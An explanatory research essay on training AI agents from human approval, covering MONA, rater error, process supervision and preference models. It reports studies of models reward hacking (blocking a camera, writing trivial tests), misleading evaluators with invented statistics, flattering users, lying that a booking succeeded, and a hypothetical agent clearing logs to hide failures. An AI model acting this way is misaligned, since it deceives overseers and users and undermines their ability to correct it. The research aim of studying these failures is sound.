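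A plausible explanation is that someone whose message started a quarrel can see that the advice was bad, while someone who now believes in a conspiracy thinks he has learned something. Most users in the second group still expressed their belief and showed no regret. Later outcomes are therefore a poor check if only the person misled by the advice assesses them.

The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers often used regret as one sign that an action had gone wrong, which partly explains the low ratings for that group. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The bias may also be weaker in the signals that developers train on. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to select answers to 360 test prompts, the rate of disempowering answers changed little.

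### What happens when reviewers are busy

Even a good judge needs time. The best recent evidence on workload comes from people deciding whether to accept an AI system's work, not from people labelling data to train one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product.

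By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
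| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Among the changes that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing wrong. He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. The AI-written changes also received about 9% more human comments, so reviewers evidently weren't approving all of them without scrutiny.

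He and colleagues checked later outcomes for signs that quality had fallen. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. Human scrutiny decreased greatly, but there was no sudden rise in visible failures.

One possible reason is that the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. Another is that the comments people used to write were mostly about style. The damage may also take longer to appear, because reversals don't capture code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The company's figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and they come from a single firm that was unusually keen on AI. Planting known faults in a sample of changes, with a safeguard to keep them out of the product,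 would directly measure how many the busier reviewers miss.

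## What happens when a policy is trained on approval that contains errors?

A reviewer who misses 30% of faults may miss different ones from day to day, depending on how tired she is, or she may miss the same kind every time. She could get the same score on a test with planted faults in both cases. An agent trained on her approval can learn to make the kind of mistake she always misses, but it can't learn much from misses that vary with her tiredness.

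### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Looking for the cause of the frozen website is worth 9 points, and restarting it is worth 5. Suppose the shop owner's ratings contain *random error*, meaning that they are right on average but vary, here with a standard deviation of 3 points. About two thirds of her ratings then fall within 3 points of the true value. If she rates each action once, the chance that she rates the restart higher is 17%. If the learner averages nine ratings of each action, the typical error shrinks by a factor of √9 = 3, and the chance falls to 0.2%.

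Now suppose she also adds 5 points to any action with visible results. This is *systematic error*, and it raises her average rating of a restart to 10. Averaging more of her ratings then brings the learner's estimate closer to this incorrect value.

| Ratings of each action | Chance that the restart comes out on top: random error only | Random error plus 5 points for every restart |
|---|---|---|
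| 1 | 17% | 59% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 76% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 99% |

More feedback from a biased overseer therefore makes the agent more reliably wrong.

Errors that look random across actions can still be systematic for the agent. Many systems train the agent on a model's predictions of the overseer's ratings. Such a model might overrate some actions and underrate others with no obvious pattern, but it makes the same error every time the agent takes the same action, so rating the action again doesn't correct it.

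### Choosing the highest rating selects for error

Suppose the agent proposes several equally good repairs. The owner rates each one once, and her errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The agent chooses the repair with the highest rating, which is the one she overrated most.

| Number of equally good repairs | Average overrating of the top-rated one, in standard deviations |
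|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If the rating errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-rated of 1,000 repairs looks nearly 10 points better than it is. The shop loses nothing by choosing it, because all the repairs in this example are equally good, but the owner will be disappointed.

Real repairs differ in quality. If their true values also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the top-rated of 100 is on average 5.3 points better than a typical repair, and the owner's rating overstates its value by 5.3 points. A perfect judge would have picked one 7.5 points better than typical. So the agent still gains a good deal from noisy approval, and gains more by considering more repairs.

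That conclusion depends on large errors being as rare as outstanding repairs. It fails for tricks like erasing the evidence of freezes, which gets a perfect rating but does no good.

The owner can check for this kind of overrating by rating the winning repair again on another day. If her error was random, the new rating will be close to the true value on average, but if she holds a mistaken belief about the repair, she will probably make the same mistake again.

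### A small average error can still ruin the policy

Training also changes which actions the agent takes, so approval that was accurate for the old policy may be inaccurate for the new one. Suppose that 999 times out of 1,000, the agent looks for the cause of a freeze, which is worth 9 points, and the owner rates this correctly. The other time, it clears the log that records the freezes, which is worth 0, but she rates it at 15.

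Her average error over the agent's current behaviour is 0.015 points, so a spot check would probably find nothing wrong. But training makes highly rated actions more common, and eventually the agent clears the log every time. Her average error is then 15 points, and the shop loses 9 points per freeze. The bound on the loss from inaccurate approval therefore uses the largest error, not the average.

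Developers often penalise an agent for moving away from its starting policy. Under the usual form of this penalty, the best new policy is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(rating / β)

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The log-clearing action has an advantage of 6 points in the ratings. With β at 3, the agent clears the log 0.7% of the time. With β at 1 it does so 29% of the time, and with β at 0.5, 99% of the time.

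A strong penalty therefore works, but it would equally hold back a rare action that really deserved a 15. Farquhar and colleagues add that an action's distance from the starting policy isn't directly related to how dangerous it is. They also think the right penalty strength is hard to choose if the overseer can't tell when reward hacking is happening.

### How a learner can allow for unreliable labels

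A learner that knows how often the overseer is wrong can trust her accordingly. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat the labels "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Their method, called Advise, uses an estimate of C, the probability that a label is correct. If an action has Δ (delta) more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

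C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8 and a net three "right" labels, this gives

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 = 98.5%

Each "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is good by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each "wrong" label divides them by 4. Confidence therefore depends only on how many more "right" labels there are than "wrong" ones, so 53 "right" and 50 "wrong" give the same confidence as three "right" and no "wrong". The formula starts from even odds, which may be too generous. If only one action in ten were good, three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones would justify a confidence of 88%.

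The agent in this method also learns from rewards, and it multiplies the probabilities from the two sources. If the labels favour a search over a restart by 16 to 1, and the agent's own experience favours the restart by 3 to 2, the combined odds are 32 to 3 in favour of the search. An agent that learns only from approval has no second source to correct a bad label.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. A person first marked the best action in every state, and a simulated teacher then gave labels with a chosen rate of random mistakes. Advise did about as well as an agent without labels, or better, in every condition, even when only 55% of the labels were correct. Three rival methods, which turned the labels into rewards or values, sometimes did worse than the agent without labels.

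These results depend on how the mistakes arose. The method assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and errs only in communicating it, as if she sometimes pressed the wrong button. Suppose instead that the shop owner always presses the button she means to but misunderstands one action in five. Her labels are still right 80% of the time. But if she calls an action "right" three times, the second and third labels only repeat the first, so the chance that the action is good stays at 80%. The 20% chance of error is thirteen times what the formula gives. Labels from three colleagues who had all learned the same mistaken rule would be no more reliable than labels from one.

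When the owner makes both kinds of mistake, a long run of "right" labels can be weaker evidence than a short one. Suppose she misunderstands 10% of actions and always mislabels them, and presses the wrong button 11% of the time on the rest, so that about 80% of all her labels are correct. After three "right" labels in a row, an action has an 86% chance of being good. After twenty in a row the chance is only 47%, because she would probably have pressed the wrong button at least once if she had understood the action. Advise would compute a chance near 100% from the same twenty labels.

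### MONA with noisy foresight

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well MONA tolerates random error in Camera Dropbox, a simple game played on a grid. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, which earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when a camera pointed at the hole detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01.

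To simulate an overseer, the researchers computed the best policy for a corrected reward that penalises the second box. They took the value of each state under that policy, added normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and used the result as approval. They also varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps of actual reward the agent takes into account. A one-step horizon gives MONA, and a whole-episode horizon gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

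With exact approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended. Longer horizons made reward hacking more likely. As noise in the approval increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon that gave strong performance without hacking.

The small differences between rewards may explain why noise makes a short horizon harder to use. A position five steps from success is worth about 0.95, and one six steps away about 0.94. A one-step agent therefore often has to follow differences of about a hundredth of a point, while one of the tests used noise with a standard deviation of 0.9. An agent that looks further ahead can plan for the box going into the hole, which earns a whole point regardless of the noise. But if it looks far enough ahead, it can also plan for the second box going in, which is undesirable.

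Without approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than with very noisy approval. A likely explanation is that an agent that looks several steps ahead can reach many states and will head for those whose approval the noise inflates most, including some where a box blocks the camera.

The experiment simulates an overseer who knows what she wants but rates carelessly. It adds noise to approval values from a policy that behaves as intended, and the noise is as likely to lower the rating of a blocked camera as to raise it. The experiment doesn't test what happens if the overseer consistently thinks a blocked camera is fine.

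Another of their tasks comes closer to systematic error. A language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes the program. The score for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover enough cases. The score for the program depends mainly on how many of those tests it passes. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts lists, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged.

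The MONA agent learned from the same scores but wrote more varied tests, and its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The gap in the scoring did little harm because the benefit of exploiting it came one step later. If the scoring had overrated something in the tests themselves, such as long names, the MONA agent would have learned to write them.

### When a model has to learn the approval

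The overseer in Camera Dropbox started from a perfect policy. Without one, designers have to learn approval from examples, as Heath (2026) tried to do in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled situations and actions, one to predict the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval.

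| Training method | Training steps | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | about 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | about 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and the last from Heath's run. An episode can last 50 steps, so the agent with learned approval may have had only about 30 attempts at the task, while the others had at least 20,000. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the 0% in the last row is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

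The 11.9% is almost as hard to interpret, because either poor approval or too little training could explain it. Training with exact approval for the same 1,536 steps would help show which. Heath also reports mostly single runs, so another run might give a noticeably different figure. Longer training could produce a competent agent, or one that has learned to block the camera.

### When training makes people worse judges

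Human errors aren't independent noise, and a policy can learn during training to exploit the ones that increase its reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

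The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

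| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

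The evaluators worked at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model had become better at inventing convincing statistics and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

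Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. These models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison is good evidence that the flaws in the reward caused the problem, since an accurate reward doesn't seem to teach a model to hide its mistakes.

The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. The mechanism is more general, and MONA wouldn't prevent it, because the policy makes a misleading argument and is rewarded for it in the same step.

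### A few persuadable users

Errors can also vary from one overseer to another. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that sound feedback from most people doesn't cancel out the errors of the rest if the model can tell whom it is talking to.

Researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits such as drug use. When only 2% of the users rewarded the model for encouraging their habit, it learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage the habit, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

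Accurate feedback from most users doesn't necessarily protect the few who reward harmful advice. Suppose 98% of users give 1 point for good advice and 0 for harmful advice, and the other 2% do the opposite. A policy that gives everyone good advice earns 0.98 on average, while one that gives everyone harmful advice earns 0.02. A policy that gives each group the advice it rewards earns 1. The highest-scoring policy therefore harms one user in fifty, even though the average error in the feedback is small.

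Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who will rate its answers. It can then exploit only errors the annotators share. Keeping the overseer's identity from the agent therefore removes one way of exploiting her, but the agent can still exploit shared errors.

In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first model stopped lying about the booking but began to talk users out of making it, which the filter failed to catch.

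Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data didn't help much either, even when they made up 75% of it. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also didn't reliably reveal the problem. When only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users were persuadable, its scores on those tests were no different from the original model's.

No real users took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. The background descriptions of persuadable users also implied that these users were gullible, though the researchers report that the results held without this hint. The study shows that a policy can learn to identify and exploit a small group of unreliable raters, but it can't show how common such people are or how strongly they would reward bad advice.

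### A chatbot update that users liked

Something similar happened with real users in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

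The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the effect. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI published no experiment that separated the new reward from the other changes, so that reward is a plausible but unproven cause.

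Training on preferences doesn't necessarily produce flattery. When Sharma and colleagues used an Anthropic preference model to select answers, the rate of disempowering answers hardly changed. The result depends largely on which other signals developers include and how heavily they weight them.

The checks before the release also show how a shared error can escape notice. OpenAI tried the new model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and looked at measures that included thumbs up and thumbs down. But if people tend to reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on such a test, so good results couldn't show whether the new reward was a mistake.

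Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the model anyway because users had responded well. It had no test specifically for flattery then. It has since said it will add one, and will block a release over problems like this even when user results look good.

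## How should the overseer be asked?

A thumbs up can mean that a chatbot's reply was correct, kind or just quick, and the developer can't tell which. Some approval error therefore comes from how the overseer is asked rather than from her judgement. A designer can reduce this error by changing how much behaviour the overseer judges at once or what answers she can give, though most of these changes introduce other errors.

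### How much should she judge at once?

The shop owner could rate every command the software agent types, an instruction such as "find out why the site freezes", or a plan for the whole month. She would probably find the instruction easiest to rate. Uesato and colleagues similarly argue that it is more natural for a person to judge where a robot should go than to judge the signals to its motors. They expect real uses of approval to involve large actions, such as instructions that a separate controller carries out.

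Small actions also make small differences, which are hard to rate accurately. Suppose a good and a bad way of doing a job differ by 4 points, and the job takes 100 commands, so each command accounts for 0.04 points on average. If the owner's ratings of whole jobs have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, she ranks the two ways wrongly about 0.2% of the time. If her ratings of single commands have errors of the same size, she ranks a good and a bad command wrongly about 49% of the time. Rating small actions is therefore practical only if her errors are smaller for smaller actions.

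Large actions have a different problem. When the overseer approves an instruction, she assumes that the controller will carry it out as she imagines. But the controller might look for the cause of the freeze by switching off payments for an afternoon.

MONA's protection also covers only reward hacking that spans several steps. In the programming task where the model writes its own tests, a model could still hack the reward within one step by writing a program that looks up the expected outputs, instead of writing easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are often easier to catch than long schemes, provided that designers shrink the step to "the largest unit that they can evaluate accurately". They add that a step should be much smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm. That might still allow long steps for a weak agent, but they think the limit may be severe for a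 strongly superhuman one, and they don't know where it lies.

An action has to be large enough to mean something to the overseer and small enough for her to check. "Restart the site" is both. But in Ngo's rocket example, a single bolt means little without the design, and the whole design may be too much to check, so there may be no suitable size for an action.

The amount of work each rating covers matters more now that agents work for hours on a single task. If an agent types a command every ten seconds for eight hours, its owner would need 24 hours to rate all 2,880 commands at thirty seconds each. She could instead rate sixteen half-hour blocks of work, spending ten minutes on each, and finish in under three hours. But if her approval of a block is the only score, training reinforces any sequence of 180 commands that earns it, including an early command that makes the later ones look better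 than they are. The designer could end a block early whenever the agent is about to do something hard to undo, such as deleting customer records, but someone would have to list those actions in advance.

### What happened when people marked every step

In mathematics, a natural step size is one line of working. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each line, while *outcome supervision* scores only the final answer.

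*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind paper, compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a language model's solution, and marked the model's first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. Judging the second condition requires some foresight, as approval does. After removing unreliable data, the researchers had labels for 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions.

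They used these labels to train a reward model, which predicts whether the steps so far are correct and helps choose the best of 96 attempts at a problem. They trained another reward model on final answers alone.

| Method | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
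| Imitation, with a reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, with a reward model trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from final answers alone gave almost as many right answers as imitating people, but more of them rested on bad reasoning. Training the reward model on human step labels was little better than training it on final answers, and the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is well within the disagreement between raters. The reward model trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps, since its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may be special to mathematics, where a bad step rarely helps. In other settings a bad step can help, as when flattery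 raises a user's rating.

Good judges were also hard to find in the study, even for grade-school math. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a test that required them to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. The team later discarded the work of four annotators because they disagreed too often with the others. The remaining annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time.

The raters did much worse at judging solutions with the right final answer. Two raters agreed 87% of the time on whether all the reasoning was sound, but since most of it was sound, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.34, compared with 0.915 for finding the first mistake in the training data. This is a problem because an overseer needs to catch bad reasoning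 behind a good result, which an automatic check of the result won't do.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used far more labels and harder problems. People marked steps in solutions from a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, giving 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. The reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each scores 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. When used to select one of many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

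Those two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical data, using the large reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels again did better, whatever the amount of data. In the same simulation, labels were about 2.6 times as useful when they went mostly to wrong solutions that a reward model had scored highly. But the researchers never used these judgements to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their results show that step labels help to pick a good solution, but not what a policy would learn if it were trained to score well on them.

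A step can also be correct but make no progress. Restarting the frozen site contains no mistake, but it is worth 4 points less than looking for the cause. An overseer who only checks for mistakes hasn't given the kind of approval that MONA or decoupled approval needs.

In more recent work, people often check labels instead of writing them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a move towards automated labels, partly to save annotators' time. A program can do the checking in logic, where *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) used the theorem prover Z3 to test whether each step was valid. For agents, whose actions are seldom plainly right or wrong, researchers estimate the labels from the task's outcome, which brings back some of the problems that approval was meant to avoid.

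In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labelled each step taken by a system that searches documents to answer questions. The research team checked 50 runs by hand, and their labels agreed with the model's 84% of the time. In what appears to be a separate audit by a more capable model, κ was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage added anything new and useful. That last figure is rough, because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but it measures agreement on the judgement closest to approval.

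### Scores, comparisons and corrections

An overseer who gives scores has to keep a scale in her head, and the people who trained virtual dogs changed theirs according to how the dog had been behaving. Christiano suggested asking for comparisons. He defines a function C(a, a′) as how much better action a is than action a′, and requires it to be antisymmetric:

C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a)

Comparing the two actions directly lets the owner ignore whatever they have in common. Suppose she instead estimates what the shop will be worth in a year if the agent restarts the site, and again if it looks for the cause. Looking for the cause is worth 4 points more, but each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 30 points, so she will rank the actions wrongly 46% of the time. If she considers only how the two futures would differ, and her error about the difference has a standard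 deviation of 3 points, she will be wrong 9% of the time. Christiano hoped that errors would shrink like this when the actions are similar, but he didn't test it.

Antisymmetry also removes any bias towards the option she sees first. Say this bias is worth 6 points. With the restart listed first, she prefers the restart by 6 − 4 = 2 points. With the search listed first, she prefers the search by 6 + 4 = 10. Half the difference between these answers is 4, the search's correct lead. But if she adds 5 points to any action with visible results, she adds them in both orders, and the restart still wins.

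Comparisons can also work when the overseer's preferences are inconsistent. She might prefer a restart to a search, a search to an upgrade, and an upgrade to a restart, which no set of scores could represent. Christiano proposes a game in which two agents each choose an action, and each is rewarded according to how she compares its action with the other's. If the three preferences are equally strong, the agents end up choosing each action a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. They never choose a fourth action that she thinks is worse than all three.

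If the overseer only says which action is better, however, the learner doesn't learn how much better it is. That matters when one decision is worth a cent and another is worth thousands of dollars. She could state the difference in a fixed unit, such as the amount of money that would make up for taking the worse action. Christiano warns that the unit must keep its value, because if she came to think money was worthless, every choice would seem enormously important when measured in money.

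When serious decisions are rare, he suggests training on them more often and reducing their scores in proportion. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is worth 1,000 points and the others are worth 1 each. If half the training examples are of the rare kind, they appear 500 times as often as they should, so the designer divides their scores by 500. The common ones appear about half as often as they should, so the designer doubles their scores. Both kinds now score about 2, and each has the same total influence as before. This method won't help if the owner fails to recognise a serious decision, for example if she mistakes the deletion of a log for routine housekeeping.

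She could also correct the agent by naming the action it should have taken. Corrections help when all the agent's proposals are poor, since ratings can only identify the least bad. Uesato and colleagues tried a method of this kind, called DAgger, in their apple-collecting task. During training the agent chose 90% of the actions and a demonstrator chose the rest, while the agent learned to copy what the demonstrator would have done in each situation. Its mean return was 14.0, about the same as DA-PG's 13.7, but the comparison wasn't equal because DAgger received its feedback through a channel it couldn't tamper with. Corrections require the overseer to know a better action, and they don't show how much each mistake matters.

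### What if she can't tell?

The overseer will be unable to judge some actions. If she has to answer anyway, she will probably judge them by how they look, and the agent can learn to make its actions look good to her. A "cannot judge" button avoids this, but the designer then has to decide what the learner should do when she presses it.

The simplest choice is to ignore actions the overseer can't judge. But if a visibly bad action loses the agent 5 points and one she can't judge loses it nothing, an agent that can't find a good action does better to propose something obscure. The labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) instead count a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. This encourages reasoning that people can follow, but it also penalises sound steps that are hard to check. Lightman and colleagues used a neutral label for ambiguous steps, which let them decide later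 whether to count these as good or bad.

Abstaining works well if the judge knows when to abstain. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, one system had an error rate of 14.1% on all problems. When it could decline the 30% where its reward model was least confident, its error rate on the rest was 2.7%. But that result relied on a trained model's confidence, and people who confidently accept a persuasive wrong answer would not abstain.

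### What does she think the question means?

Two overseers can have the same values and the same forecast but give opposite answers, because they understand the question differently. When a person compares two stretches of behaviour, learning algorithms usually assume that she goes by summed rewards:

probability of preferring 1 to 2 = logistic(sum of rewards in 1 − sum of rewards in 2)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for a difference of 0 and approaches 100% as the difference grows.

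The rival model goes by *regret*, which is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. It measures how far an action falls short of the best one available:

regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

where V*(s) is the value of the state under the best possible behaviour. The regret of a longer stretch is the sum over its actions, and people tend to prefer the stretch with less.

If the owner compares only the first step of each plan for the frozen site, the summed-reward model predicts that she will prefer the restart with probability logistic(5) = 99%, while the regret model predicts that she will prefer the search with probability logistic(4) = 98%. If she answers by regret but the algorithm assumes summed rewards, it will infer that she enjoys searching for its own sake.

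Regret also doesn't depend on luck. If restoring a backup was the best decision but happened to fail, its regret is still zero. A third model, based on the change in expected return, would count the failure against the decision. The two models give the same result when the outcomes of actions don't depend on chance.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the preference model the algorithm assumes (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*). Participants learned to drive a delivery vehicle around a grid. They lost a point or two for most moves, gained 50 for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They then saw pairs of short paths and chose one from each.

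The researchers tried three changes. They showed some participants each path's summed reward or regret next to it, without telling them to use the number. They taught others to calculate one of these quantities. For the rest, they changed only the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage participants to judge by summed reward, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage them to judge by regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

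| What changed | Intended model | People (changed / control) | Did answers fit it better? | Did the algorithm learn better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
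| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Wording | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

In a version of the game with random tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage judgements based on the change in expected return, but it significantly shifted answers towards regret. Designers therefore can't assume that a question will have the effect they intend.

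The display was only a demonstration, because anyone who could calculate the true regret wouldn't need to ask people. The other groups were small, and the statistical tests treated each of a person's 50 or so answers as a separate observation, so a few unusual participants could have affected the results. The researchers also excluded people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. This removed 33 of 60 people in the wording experiment. In the training experiment, it removed 9 of 19 from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned about regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report checking whether their training merely taught people the game better, but the uneven exclusions make the groups harder to compare.

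### Does fitting the model make an answer accurate?

An answer that fits the summed-reward model can work for one algorithm and fail badly for another. The owner is right when she reports that a restart has "better immediate outcomes". An algorithm that adds up rewards over time can use her answer and still learn that searching leads to better outcomes later. A myopic agent that treats the same answer as approval will keep restarting the site indefinitely.

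For approval, regret is the right model to aim for, because ranking actions from least to most regret is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest Q*. In the delivery game the researchers calculated regret from the true rewards, so participants whose answers fitted regret better also judged the paths more accurately. Training therefore made people more accurate, at least in the game they had trained on. It did not help when they moved to a new game, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them. There was also less room for improvement, because even without training, people's answers in the new game fitted regret better than the other group's answers fitted summed rewards after training.

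The participants knew every reward in the game, and the grid was small enough to see at a glance. The shop owner has to supply that knowledge herself. If she believes that a restart will fix the site for good, she will say that it "reflects better decision-making", and given that belief, her answer will fit the regret model perfectly. Regret also doesn't account for an agent that botches its repairs. The designer could instead ask which action would leave the shop better off in a month, given what this agent usually does next. That question is closer to what an accurate rating requires, but it is harder to answer, and the delivery experiments didn't test anything like it.

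## Should the overseer see what the action led to?

The shop owner could wait a month before rating the action, so that she doesn't have to forecast its effects. If she believes that a restart fixes the website for good, she will see it freeze again and stop overrating restarts. But suppose the agent cleared the log that records the freezes. After a month, her report will show no freezes, and she will rate that action highly. She would have had no reason to approve of clearing the log if she had been asked in advance.

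The overseer gives *foresight approval* before she sees what an action led to, and *hindsight approval* afterwards. Hindsight approval corrects her mistaken predictions, but it also rewards actions that only make the results look good. MONA relies on foresight approval for this reason, but other researchers have argued that foresight approval is more dangerous.

### What MONA maximises

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the whole return. MONA replaces all the later rewards with the overseer's approval, so it maximises only two terms:

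r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval. Farquhar and colleagues' main restriction on the approval is that it should not depend on observing what the agent's action led to.

Within that limit, approval could come from a handwritten rule, a person's score or a model trained on such scores. A designer who trains on recorded actions can also use slow and expensive assessments, such as those of a research team. The agent may explain its action before the overseer rates it, although this gives the agent more opportunity to persuade her to approve a bad one.

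An existing training program needs only a small change. The designer cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual update.

### Tracing what the agent can gain from

Farquhar and colleagues analyse MONA with a *causal influence diagram*, which has an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a score that training counts towards the action. In the shop, one such path is:

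clear the log → the log is empty → next month's report shows no freezes → the owner gives a high rating

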